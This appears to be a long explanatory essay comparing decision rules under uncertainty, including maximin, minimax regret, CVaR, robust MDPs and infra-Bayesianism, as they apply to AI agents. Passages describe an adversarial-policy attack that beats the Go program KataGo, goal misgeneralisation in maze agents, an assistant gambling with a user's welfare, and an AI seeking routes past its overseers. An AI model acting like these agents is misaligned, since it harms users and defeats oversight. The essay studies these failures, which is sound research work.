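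The example assumes that utility is proportional to money. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would also open drawer A if it thought the chance of facing box 1 was above five in six. A tiny amount of risk aversion changes the result under both rules. A maxmin agent with constant absolute risk aversion switches to drawer B once its coefficient α passes about 0.00000002. The game shows that the maxmin rule adds no caution about known odds, but a maxmin agent can also have a curved utility function, which makes it cautious about known odds as well as unknown ones.

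Soares's other example is a tennis match between two players, one far better than the other. The match is over, and a friend has given the agent a complicated logical sentence that is true exactly when one of the players, Anabel, won. The agent has not worked out whether the sentence is true. It may feel that its probability for Anabel should be either 0 or 1, without knowing which. If its set of distributions includes both, the lowest expected payoff of a bet on either player is the loss of the whole stake, so the agent will turn down odds of a billion to one even when it can choose which player to bet on.

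This is a more serious problem, though it depends on an extreme set of distributions. If the agent instead allowed Anabel's chance to lie anywhere from 1 to 99 per cent, it would accept any odds better than 99 to 1. Even with the extreme set, it would back both players at once, or let a coin toss choose the player if it could not back out afterwards. But the maxmin rule does not specify how wide the set should be, and the agent's behaviour depends largely on that choice, just as it depends on the choice of scenarios under maximin.

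### Does caution belong in the utilities?

Soares argues that caution belongs in the utilities and needs no new decision rule. Suppose someone can either take $100 for certain or roll a fair thousand-sided die, paying $898 on a 1 and receiving $101 on anything else. The gamble has the higher expected value, at $100.001. Soares would still take the $100, because losing $898 hurts more than the extra dollar helps. An expected utility maximiser with constant absolute risk aversion would make the same choice if its risk-aversion coefficient were above about 0.000002.

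He would also refuse to pay $1,000,000 for a ticket that pays $2,000,001 if a coin lands heads, and would refuse the same ticket on tails, but he would buy both together because that guarantees a $1 profit. Refusing bets individually but accepting them together is typical of maxmin agents, and this example shows that ordinary risk aversion can produce the same pattern.

This answers the problem of risk, but it helps less when the agent does not know the probabilities. Suppose a precaution lowers utility by 1 unit and prevents a loss of 1,000 units, and the agent knows only that the chance of the loss is between 0.0001 and 0.01. An expected utility maximiser should take the precaution if the chance is above 0.001. The agent can calculate that threshold from the utilities, but it cannot tell from them whether the true chance is above or below it.

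The designer could make the agent buy in every case by inflating the loss to more than 10,000 units. But the agent would then also buy when it knew the chance was exactly 0.0002, although the precaution would cost five times the expected loss it prevents. A maxmin agent buys when the range is wide and declines when it knows the chance is 0.0002. No single assignment of utilities to the outcomes produces both choices for every best guess within the range.

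Ellsberg's urn separates the two problems more clearly, because risk aversion cannot explain the choices people commonly make. Soares would reply that an agent should form its best estimate and treat any remaining doubt as ordinary uncertainty. This policy is consistent, but it rejects ambiguity aversion without explaining it.

Laboratory experiments suggest that people's aversion to ambiguity is more than a misunderstanding of the bets. In *Randomization Advice and Ambiguity Aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) found that their subjects did not fully understand the problem, but that further explanation moved choices towards ambiguity aversion, whether or not those choices also fitted expected utility. This does not show that a capable agent would share the preference.

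### Conditions that favour worst-case reasoning

The philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice was Harsanyi's target, never recommended maximin for everyday decisions. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, lists three conditions under which Rawls thought it made sense. The chooser cannot estimate the probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and risks outcomes it could hardly accept if it chooses another option. Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions held.

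Expected utility can account for most of this. Suppose the guaranteed minimum has a utility of 0, the largest possible gain has a utility of 1, and ruin has a utility of −1,000. A gamble between the gain and ruin is better than the guaranteed minimum only if the chance of ruin is below 1 in 1,001. An expected utility maximiser therefore takes the guaranteed minimum unless it is very sure that ruin is unlikely, and it doesn't need an exact probability to make that choice. This fits Harsanyi's claim that maximin is reasonable only where it gives an expected utility about as high as the best available. If the agent cannot tell whether the chance of ruin is above or below 1 in 1,001, maximin still selects the guaranteed minimum, but an expected utility maximiser has to either pick a probability or use some other rule.

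Sunstein's earlier article *Maximin* (2020) lists four situations in which the rule is attractive, but in most of them expected value is enough to justify caution. If the worst outcomes are terrible and fairly likely, or unlikely but so terrible that they dominate the average, ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies avoiding them. If the distribution has "fat tails", meaning that extreme outcomes are more probable than usual, expected value also justifies more precautions, provided the agent knows the distribution. In the fourth situation, nobody can assign probabilities.

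Sunstein thinks such complete ignorance is rare, because regulators can often at least put the risk of a catastrophe within a range, such as 1 to 5 per cent. But he thinks it does occur, and he rejects the usual fallback of treating all possibilities as equally likely, because ignorance gives no more reason for equal probabilities than for any others. In an example he borrows from the social theorist Jon Elster, a political scientist could state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but hardly anyone would act on it. Still, an agent that has to choose will act as if the chance of ruin were above or below the threshold, whether or not it has a good reason for either.

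Even when probabilities are unknown, the case for maximin depends on how much the agent gives up to avoid the worst case. Suppose that allowing a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. Under maximin, the agent would ban it, although the loss is small and the possible gain is very large. Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much the agent loses by avoiding it. An agent can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities.

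The advice to protect against the worst case is nearly trivial when protection requires giving up almost nothing, but protection that requires large sacrifices may have worst cases of its own. Sunstein's examples include staying at home indefinitely to avoid every pandemic, and giving up AI's health and safety benefits to remove its worst risks.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who applied Rawls's conditions to environmental policy, added that only credible threats should count. Sunstein replies that dismissing a threat as unrealistic already assigns it some probability. This brings back the problem from Harsanyi's example of the two jobs, but in a milder form, because deciding whether a threat is credible takes much less knowledge than estimating its probability exactly.

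### Adversaries and rare failures

A real adversary is another reason to prepare for the worst, and one that Soares accepts. Estimates of how often a system fails usually come from ordinary use, but an adversary chooses the situations the system faces, so a failure that almost never occurs by chance may occur nearly every time.

The best evidence for this comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker had no access to the weights of KataGo's neural network, but it could feed positions to the network and use the output to predict KataGo's replies while planning its own moves.

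The attacker learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captured. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often detects the threat only one move before the capture. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker is not otherwise good at Go, and human amateurs can beat it.

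Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running a small share of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already in progress. The original attacker soon won almost no games, but it recovered much of its success with further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. One alternated between training attackers and training KataGo against them for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes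 the board differently.

The table gives some of the results. A "visit" is one step of the search the program runs before each move, so more visits mean stronger play. Wang and colleagues measured the first three win rates, and Tseng and colleagues measured the others.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| The same | 10 million | 72% |
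| KataGo in May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, with more such training | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with further additions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of these attacks are variations on the ring. The exception is the attack that won 91 per cent of games, which gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly and then leaves it unable to recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The defences made attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. But it needed less than 5 per cent of the computation that went into the program it attacked, and none of the defended programs was safe from every attack. *A Study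 of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists such exploits among KataGo's imperfections.

These results do not require a new decision rule either. An expected utility maximiser that knows an opponent is searching for its weak points will assign a high probability to having them exploited. Soares says that he would then be as defensive as any maxmin agent, and would go back to playing the odds when the opponent left. But it is hard to know how capable the opponent is. KataGo's confidence was well founded against the opponents it had trained on but badly wrong against this one. An agent that cannot estimate its opponent's abilities has more reason to plan for the worst case, a very capable opponent, than an agent that faces only the weather.

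### Unrealistic adversaries

Researchers can also assume the wrong adversary. In 2018 much of the work on attacks against machine learning dealt with images altered very slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed the work on defences and found that most of it concerned "toy games" with no connection to a specific security problem. In more than fifty papers, the attacker received a random image and could make only small changes to it. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible.

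Their best-known example is the stop sign. Several papers imagined an attacker who subtly alters a sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Such an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them down. Real attackers, such as spammers and writers of malicious software, usually build their inputs from scratch and do not care what they resemble. A defence against the worst small change may therefore leave the system open to much easier attacks.

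Gilmer and colleagues also ask who moves first. Researchers usually assumed that the defender builds one model and the attacker then studies it. A spam filter's owner, however, can update it after each new wave of spam. The Go attacks depend partly on the defender staying fixed. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, and the attacker did much worse once KataGo had trained on similar positions. But it met most of Gilmer and colleagues' other requirements, since it had a clear goal, its access to KataGo was specified, and it made only legal moves.

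### Testing a design and predicting an agent

Engineers often assume the worst without expecting it to happen. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris distinguishes several reasons for doing so, which he thinks people often confuse. One is that something is working against you. If an AI system with harmful goals is looking for a way past its human overseers, blocking some routes may achieve little, because it will use another.

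It can also be realistic to assume the worst when most of the possible outcomes are bad, even though nothing is selecting for bad ones. Shlegeris puts the ordinary training of AI systems in this category. Training does not search for unsafe systems, so if it had a 50 per cent chance of producing a safe one, nothing would be working to lower that chance. How common bad outcomes are therefore matters here, whereas against an intelligent opponent, the existence of any bad outcome may be enough to justify assuming the worst.

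People also assume the worst for reasons that don't depend on how likely it is. A cryptographer designing a way to send secret messages assumes that an eavesdropper reads everything. This is usually false, but a method that works under that assumption also works when the eavesdropper reads less. Researchers may also concentrate on bad scenarios because their work would make the most difference there.

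Suppose the chance of success, P, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as work progresses. A small amount of extra progress then raises P in proportion to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when P is 1 or 99 per cent. The same work is therefore about 25 times as useful when P is 50 per cent as when it is 1 or 99 per cent. A researcher who expects success should look at scenarios that are worse than expected, and one who expects failure should look at scenarios that are better, because P is closer to 50 per cent in those scenarios.

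Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with a simpler way to divide these reasons, into reasons to believe that things will go badly and reasons to direct effort at cases in which they do. Neither kind implies that the agent under study will itself assume the worst. A designer who maximises expected utility may run worst-case tests because failures do serious harm and tests take little effort, whatever rule the tested program follows. KataGo, for example, went through very severe worst-case testing while choosing moves by estimating its chance of winning, and it showed little sign of caution. Predicting that an agent will reason by worst cases requires evidence about how people built it or how it behaves.

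### One choice and many copies

The worst case is also different when many copies of an agent face the same kind of choice. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes an automated rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Going to the second accident saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma expects that many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. She thinks this is even clearer if the chance of saving three is only 34 per cent, which gives an average of 1.02.

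Suppose a designer must make the same choice for 100 rescue centres. Always choosing the certain rescue saves exactly 100 people. Always taking the 50 per cent gamble saves 150 on average and, if the cases are independent, will almost certainly save more than 100. The table shows how likely the gamble is to save fewer people than the safe policy.

| Number of independent cases | 50% chance of saving three | 34% chance of saving three |
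|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66% |
| 10 | 17% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 46% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 8% |

Thoma argues that it would be unreasonable for the designer to keep choosing the certain rescue in the 50 per cent case. With a 34 per cent chance, the gamble has a much smaller advantage, and 100 cases barely reduce the chance of doing worse. Reducing it to 1 per cent takes about 27,000 cases. The argument from large numbers therefore depends on the size of the advantage as well as the number of copies.

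A maximin agent prefers the certain rescues however many times the choice is repeated, because all the gambles might fail. Repetition also makes no difference to an agent with constant absolute risk aversion, because its certainty equivalent for a set of independent gambles is the sum of its certainty equivalents for each one. If its coefficient of risk aversion is above about 0.48 per life saved, it prefers one certain rescue to the 50 per cent gamble, and 100 certain rescues to 100 such gambles. Many people would choose the certain rescue in a single case but the gambles when there are 100. Thoma notes that this common pattern, which the economist Paul Samuelson discussed in 1963, is hard to reconcile with expected utility.

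Here, though, the two choices can belong to different people. It is often unclear on whose behalf an artificial agent is acting, which Thoma calls the *moral proxy problem*. If it acts for the individual users or officials who would otherwise have made the decision, it should reflect their attitudes to risk, perhaps through a setting they can adjust. If it acts for the designers or regulators who control thousands of copies, it should be close to risk-neutral in each choice.

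Cautious copies will almost certainly save fewer lives in total than risk-neutral ones. But risk-neutral copies will sometimes save nobody when they could have saved someone for certain, and the user in that case may have to live with a decision they would never have made. Sharing responsibility between users and designers does not solve the problem, because someone still has to decide whether to evaluate a single choice or all the copies' choices together.

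The argument for risk neutrality assumes that the cases are independent. If the same sensor fault or mistaken belief affects all 100 copies, the designer may face a 50 per cent chance of saving 300 people and a 50 per cent chance of saving none, which is the original gamble with stakes 100 times as large. Copies of one AI system are especially likely to share weaknesses, and an adversary that finds a weakness in one copy can use it against all of them. For example, the ring attack on KataGo worked in 973 of 1,000 games.

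Scale can also favour caution when a single failure would ruin everyone. Suppose each copy of an agent takes a one-in-a-million risk of causing an irreversible disaster. A user who considers only their own copy might reasonably ignore that risk. But if a million copies take it independently, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. A designer who maximises expected utility over all the copies therefore has reason to be much more cautious than any single user.

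## Which decision rules do training methods build into agents?

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The standard objective is an expected value. Researchers who want a more cautious or more reliable agent use a different objective, and most of the rules described so far correspond to one of these alternatives.

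The usual model is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. In state s the agent takes an action a, earns a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A *policy* assigns an action, possibly a random one, to every situation. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the standard objective as the expected discounted return,

E[Σ γ^t · r_t],

where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The best policy follows from the *Bellman equation*,

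V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)].

V(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from state s onwards. The best action maximises the sum of the immediate reward and the average value of the states it may lead to.

This agent is risk-neutral about reward. A designer can try to make it risk-averse about money by setting the reward at each step to, say, the square root of what it earns in that step. But the agent adds up rewards across steps, so this also changes how it values guaranteed payments. Without discounting, $100 in one step gives a reward of 10, while $50 in each of two steps gives a total of about 14.1. The agent would therefore pay to spread a guaranteed income over more steps, even though doing so doesn't reduce any risk.

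### Planning for the worst probabilities

Transition probabilities usually come from data, and small errors in them can change which policy is best. A *robust MDP* replaces the single P with a set of possible transition probabilities. The agent looks for the policy whose lowest expected return over that set is highest, which is maxmin expected utility applied to a whole sequence of choices. In the simplest version each state and action has its own set U(s, a). The worst case then fits directly into the Bellman equation, as *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) explains:

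V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · V(s′)].

The minimisation is a step in the calculation that researchers often describe as an adversary's move. The equation is valid because this adversary can choose the probabilities separately for each state and action, an assumption called *rectangularity*. Epstein and Schneider's restriction on maxmin agents is the same idea. Without an assumption like this, the problem is NP-hard in general, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

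Rectangularity can make the agent over-cautious. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) notes that letting the adversary choose separately in each state overestimates the real uncertainty. Suppose a drone flies out and back. A north wind gives it a 10 per cent chance of crashing on the way out, and a south wind gives it the same chance on the way back. If the wind does not change during the trip, the chance of a crash is 10 per cent in either wind. A rectangular model allows a north wind on the way out and a south wind on the way back, so it puts the worst case at 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. The drone would therefore take a detour with a known 15 per cent chance of crashing, even though the original route is safer.

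Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use the wind around a drone as an example of a non-adversarial environment that worst-case planning treats too pessimistically. They also show that worst-case planning can fail to separate good policies from bad ones. In their example, an agent earns reward only in the second of two states. One action takes it there with probability x and another with probability 2x, where x can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If x is 0, neither action ever works, so every policy has the same worst case. But the second action is better for every other value of x. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and x = 0.1, always taking the second action is worth about 2.47, compared with 1.41 for always taking the first. Abate and colleagues therefore add a tie-breaker that excludes any policy that is never better than some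 alternative and sometimes worse.

Another example, from Grand-Clément, shows how a wide set of possibilities can make experience useless. One of two buttons always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent doesn't know which. A policy without memory can do no better than press a button at random each time. A policy that remembers its first result can press the right button from then on, which with γ = 0.9 raises the guaranteed return from about 2.37 to 4.29. If the set also includes every mixture of the two possibilities, the worst case is that both buttons work half the time, and remembering the first result no longer helps.

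Researchers can weaken the adversary in several ways. One is to limit how many times it can depart from the estimated probabilities. If the estimate for the drone is calm air and the adversary gets one departure, the worst case falls back to 10 per cent. Another is to make the adversary set the probabilities in each state before it sees which action the agent draws. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports that this typically gives better policies, but the best ones may all have to randomise as a hedge, like the coin toss between black and yellow in Ellsberg's urn.

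### Averaging only the worst outcomes

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, keeps a single set of probabilities but averages only the worst outcomes. At a level of 5 per cent, it is the average return over the worst 5 per cent of cases. For a level c, a convenient formula is

CVaR(X) = max over z of (z − (1/c) · E[max(z − X, 0)]),

where X is the random return and the best z marks the edge of the worst cases. At a level of 100 per cent, CVaR is the expected value. As the level falls towards 0, CVaR tends to the worst outcome that has any probability.

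In the four-option table from the first section, a CVaR agent takes the safe option S at levels below 40 per cent, R between 40 and 50 per cent, and E above 50 per cent. Unlike maximin, CVaR depends on the probabilities. A gamble that pays $100 except for a one-in-a-million chance of paying nothing has a CVaR of $99.998 at the 5 per cent level.

CVaR is also a form of maxmin expected value. CVaR at level c equals the lowest expected value over all distributions that multiply no outcome's probability by more than 1/c. At the 5 per cent level, the agent behaves as though each outcome could be up to 20 times as likely as it is. An agent that knows the odds exactly and maximises CVaR can therefore make the same choices as an agent that distrusts the odds and maximises its worst-case expected value.

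Training for CVaR is harder than training for the average. At the 5 per cent level, only 50 of every 1,000 practice runs count towards the objective. If those 50 all fail in the same way, the agent learns nothing from them about what to change. The agent can also behave oddly partway through a task. If early luck guarantees that it will finish outside the worst 5 per cent, its remaining choices have no effect on the objective.

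### Optimism and pessimism

Some training methods use best-case or worst-case estimates even though they are meant to produce a high average. Suppose an agent has tried action A 2,500 times with a success rate of 60 per cent, and action B 25 times with a rate of 55 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality, a cautious bound valid for samples of any size, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 57 to 63 per cent for A and about 28 to 82 per cent for B.

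An agent that can keep experimenting often does well to use the upper ends and try B. It may find that B is better than A, and if B is bad, further tries will lower its estimate of B until it returns to A. Using the lower ends could do lasting harm here, because the agent might never retry an action that failed a few times at the start.

An agent that learns from a fixed set of records can't correct its mistakes this way. If there are 100 other actions, each with a true success rate of 50 per cent and 25 recorded tries, the best of them will probably show a success rate of about 75 per cent by luck. An agent that trusts the averages will pick that action and succeed 50 per cent of the time, while one that uses the lower ends will compare about 48 per cent with A's 57 per cent and stay with A. The chance that at least one poorly tested action looks excellent by luck rises with the number of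 such actions.

Optimism resembles maximax and pessimism resembles maxmin expected value, but here both are ways of dealing with limited data. A pessimistic learner avoids actions that its data barely covers, but it will still accept a gamble with a terrible worst case if the data covers it well and the average payoff is high enough.

### Minimax regret and the wrong goal

A more specific use of minimax regret in training is to mitigate *goal misgeneralisation*, which occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study this problem with a mouse in a maze. The *true goal* is to reach a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Going to that corner is a *proxy goal* because it usually calls for the same behaviour.

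Each version of the maze is a *level*. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, for example when the cheese is in the corner. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal gets a return on the true goal that is more than C below the best possible. A policy's *regret* in a level is how far its return falls below that of the best policy for that level.

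Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of training levels, and reaching it scores 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores 0.99 on average, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 1. Ordinary training might easily stop at the corner policy. But that policy has a regret of 1 in each level where the cheese is elsewhere. If an adversary picks levels where the mouse's regret is high, it will keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it.

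Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about this. Let d be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training, and let D be the larger share after deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Let ε be how far training may fall short of a perfect result.

- **Expected value.** Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. If d is no larger than ε, some policy is within ε of the best average return in training, yet after deployment it pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls more than D × C short on the true goal.
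- **Minimax regret.** Any policy within ε of the smallest possible maximum regret also comes within ε of the best true return after deployment.

The proof of the first theorem uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere and does badly on the true goal in the distinguishing levels. This policy loses nothing in the other training levels and at most 1 in the distinguishing ones, so its average loss is at most d. The second theorem holds because the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is best in every level and has no regret anywhere. A policy within ε of that one has a regret of at most ε on the worst mix of levels, and therefore on every other mix.

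The first theorem shows that a bad policy can pass, but not how likely training is to find it. A mouse that maximised expected value exactly would also go to the cheese, because the rare levels still count towards its average score. However, they change that average by only 0.01. The two theorems also use the same ε, although getting within 0.01 of the best result in every level is much harder than getting within 0.01 on average.

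Two assumptions matter in practice: that the adversary can produce the levels the agent will meet later, and that the reward is correct in those levels. The second may be hard to guarantee, because designers are least likely to have checked the reward in unusual situations.

### What happened in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three small grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They also ran baselines with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. Ordinary training, called *domain randomisation*, drew levels at random from the fixed mix. The last column gives the approximate share of levels that had to be distinguishing for agents trained this way to learn the true goal.

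| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys as well | 10% |

Below those shares, agents were still competent. They did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in the distinguishing ones.

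The first of two regret-based methods stores 4,096 levels where the agent's regret seems highest and trains on those. The second, ACCEL, also makes random edits to stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits could copy and vary a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Both methods need an estimate of regret. A practical estimate is the agent's best score so far in a level minus its current average there. An "oracle" estimate instead uses the best possible score, which the researchers could compute because the mazes were simple.

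In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked when distinguishing levels made up 1 per cent of the training levels, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. ACCEL with the oracle estimate worked in all three environments at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. In Cheese on a Dish, ordinary training eventually succeeded at a share of 0.1 per cent when extended to 1.5 billion steps, but at lower shares it still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

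The regret-based methods also failed in some cases. When distinguishing levels were very rare, most of the methods did not find enough of them to train on. When the mix contained none, ACCEL succeeded only in a variant whose edits could freely move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate of regret did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent rarely gets a high score by luck, and the method underestimates how much better the agent could have done. Even some of the more successful mice failed at particular cheese positions although they succeeded at the surrounding ones.

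These experiments used small worlds in which the researchers knew the proxy goal and could compute the best possible score. The results are good evidence that searching for high-regret levels gives rare mistakes more weight in training, but weaker evidence that the method would work where nobody can compute the best possible score.

### Why maximin does worse here

An adversary could look for the levels where the agent scores lowest, which would be training by maximin. But in a game where the agent has to find cheese in a maze, some levels have the cheese walled off, so no policy can reach it.

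| Policy | Cheese in corner | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese walled off | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If one level is unsolvable, every policy has a worst score of 0, so maximin ranks a good mouse no higher than one that never moves. Every policy has zero regret in that level, because the best possible score there is also 0, so the regret-based adversary has no reason to choose it. Maximin has a milder form of the same problem even when every level is solvable. If the best possible score in the hardest level is 0.3, a maximin agent has no incentive to score more than 0.3 in any level.

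Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with adversaries that looked for levels with low scores instead of high regret. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80 per cent of the stored levels were unsolvable under most training mixes, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary levels. The researchers suspect that the agents did badly mainly because they had no reward to learn from, which could also happen in a solvable level that is too hard for an agent early in training.

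### When running out of resources ends the task

An agent can also look cautious or reckless when its objective is simply the expected total reward. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study a *survival bandit*, in which the agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the task ends. The agent can't lose more than it has, so with budget b a reward of R counts as max(−b, R). Its best total from round t onwards is

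v_t(b) = max over a of (E[max(−b, R_a)] + Σ P(b′ | b, a) · v_{t+1}(b′)),

where R_a is the reward from action a and the sum covers only positive budgets b′. The first term encourages risk, because it ignores part of any large loss. The second encourages caution, because an agent that goes broke gets no more rewards.

In one example, an AI assistant earns points for a user's satisfaction, and the user leaves if the total falls to zero. The last column of the table assumes that one round remains and the assistant has 10 points.

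| Reply | Possible rewards | Average | Average when losses stop at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90%: 10; 10%: −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95%: 10; 5%: −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

When its budget is low and the conversation is nearly over, the assistant gives the very detailed answer, since it will bear only a tenth of the possible loss. If the budget is low but a long conversation lies ahead, it asks the user for more detail, because keeping the user matters more than a quick gain. When the budget is large enough, it gives the moderate answer, which has the best average outcome.

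The number of rounds can have the same effect. Suppose an agent starts with $1 and in each round chooses between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. With three rounds, starting with gold gives an average final budget of $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, playing silver throughout gives $11, while starting with gold gives an average of $10. In an informal test, Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave both versions to three reasoning models from 2025, which chose gold in the three-round version and silver in the ten-round version. When told to answer quickly, they chose silver in the three-round version too.

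This matters when someone else bears the rest of the loss. The user in the first example may suffer the full 100 points of harm from a bad answer. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would not change the assistant's choice, because the assistant still can't lose more than 10. To change that choice, the designer would have to make a safer reply more rewarding. An observer who saw only the gold coin or only the request for more detail could easily infer a preference for or against risk that the agent's objective does not contain.

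### From the training objective to the agent's own rule

Each of these objectives is used to select a policy, but the policy need not perform the same calculation. Ordinary training in the maze rewarded a high average score, yet it produced mice that ran to an empty corner once the cheese had moved. A mouse trained by minimax regret also need not compare regrets to walk to the cheese. When it can see the cheese, the same path maximises expected value and minimises regret.

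To find out which rule such a mouse follows, we would have to offer it a choice on which the rules disagree, such as one piece of cheese for certain or a 50% chance of three. Its training levels contained no such choice, so we can infer little from the training objective about what it would do. Similarly, a car trained on CVaR might learn to drive slowly on ice without becoming cautious about anything else.

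A training objective is better evidence of how an agent will behave when training includes many varied gambles and the agent's choices among them affect its reward. Even then, the agent may learn a habit that fits those gambles but fails with larger stakes or unfamiliar odds. The same concern applies when people train language models to be risk-averse.

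## Can an agent learn from experience and still guard against the worst?

A robust planner guards against a set of probabilities that its designer supplies, and if that set never narrows, the planner gains little from experience. *Infra-Bayesianism* is the most developed attempt to combine worst-case choice with learning. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, posting as Vanessa and Diffractor, introduced it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Like a Bayesian agent, their agent keeps several hypotheses about the world, but each may leave part of the world undescribed. The agent learns which hypotheses hold and assumes the worst about whatever they leave open.

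### When every exact hypothesis is false

A Bayesian agent gives each of its hypotheses a probability and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. If one hypothesis is exactly true, the agent's predictions converge on what actually happens, but there is no general guarantee of this if none is. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls an environment *non-realizable* if the agent does not or cannot consider it possible when it starts to learn.

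Kosoy argues in an interview with Filan (2021) that realistic environments are like this. An agent has to work with many hypotheses at once, so each must be simpler than the agent, but the world contains the agent and perhaps other agents just as complex. The agent could also make any prediction of its own behaviour false by reading it and doing the opposite.

An agent can do very well under every hypothesis it considers and still fail badly when all of them are false. Suppose an agent watches a stream of bits and in each round chooses X, which loses nothing, or Y, which loses 1 and achieves nothing. All its hypotheses treat the bits as tosses of a coin with some fixed bias. One policy is to choose Y while the bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and to choose X forever once the pattern breaks. Whatever the bias, the pattern soon breaks, and the policy loses less than 2.2 in total on average. But if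 the bits alternate forever, it loses 1 in every round.

Kosoy's remedy is to allow partial hypotheses. Suppose every second bit is 0 and the others follow no pattern that the agent could compute. A single probability distribution has to assign probabilities to all the bits, including the ones the agent cannot predict. The set of all distributions under which every second bit is 0 captures the regularity and places no constraint on the other bits.

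A Bayesian agent could learn this regularity. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that an idealised one, which gives some weight to every computable pattern, learns that every second bit is 0. But no computer can run that agent, and the theorem covers only prediction, not actions that affect what happens next.

### Hypotheses as sets of distributions

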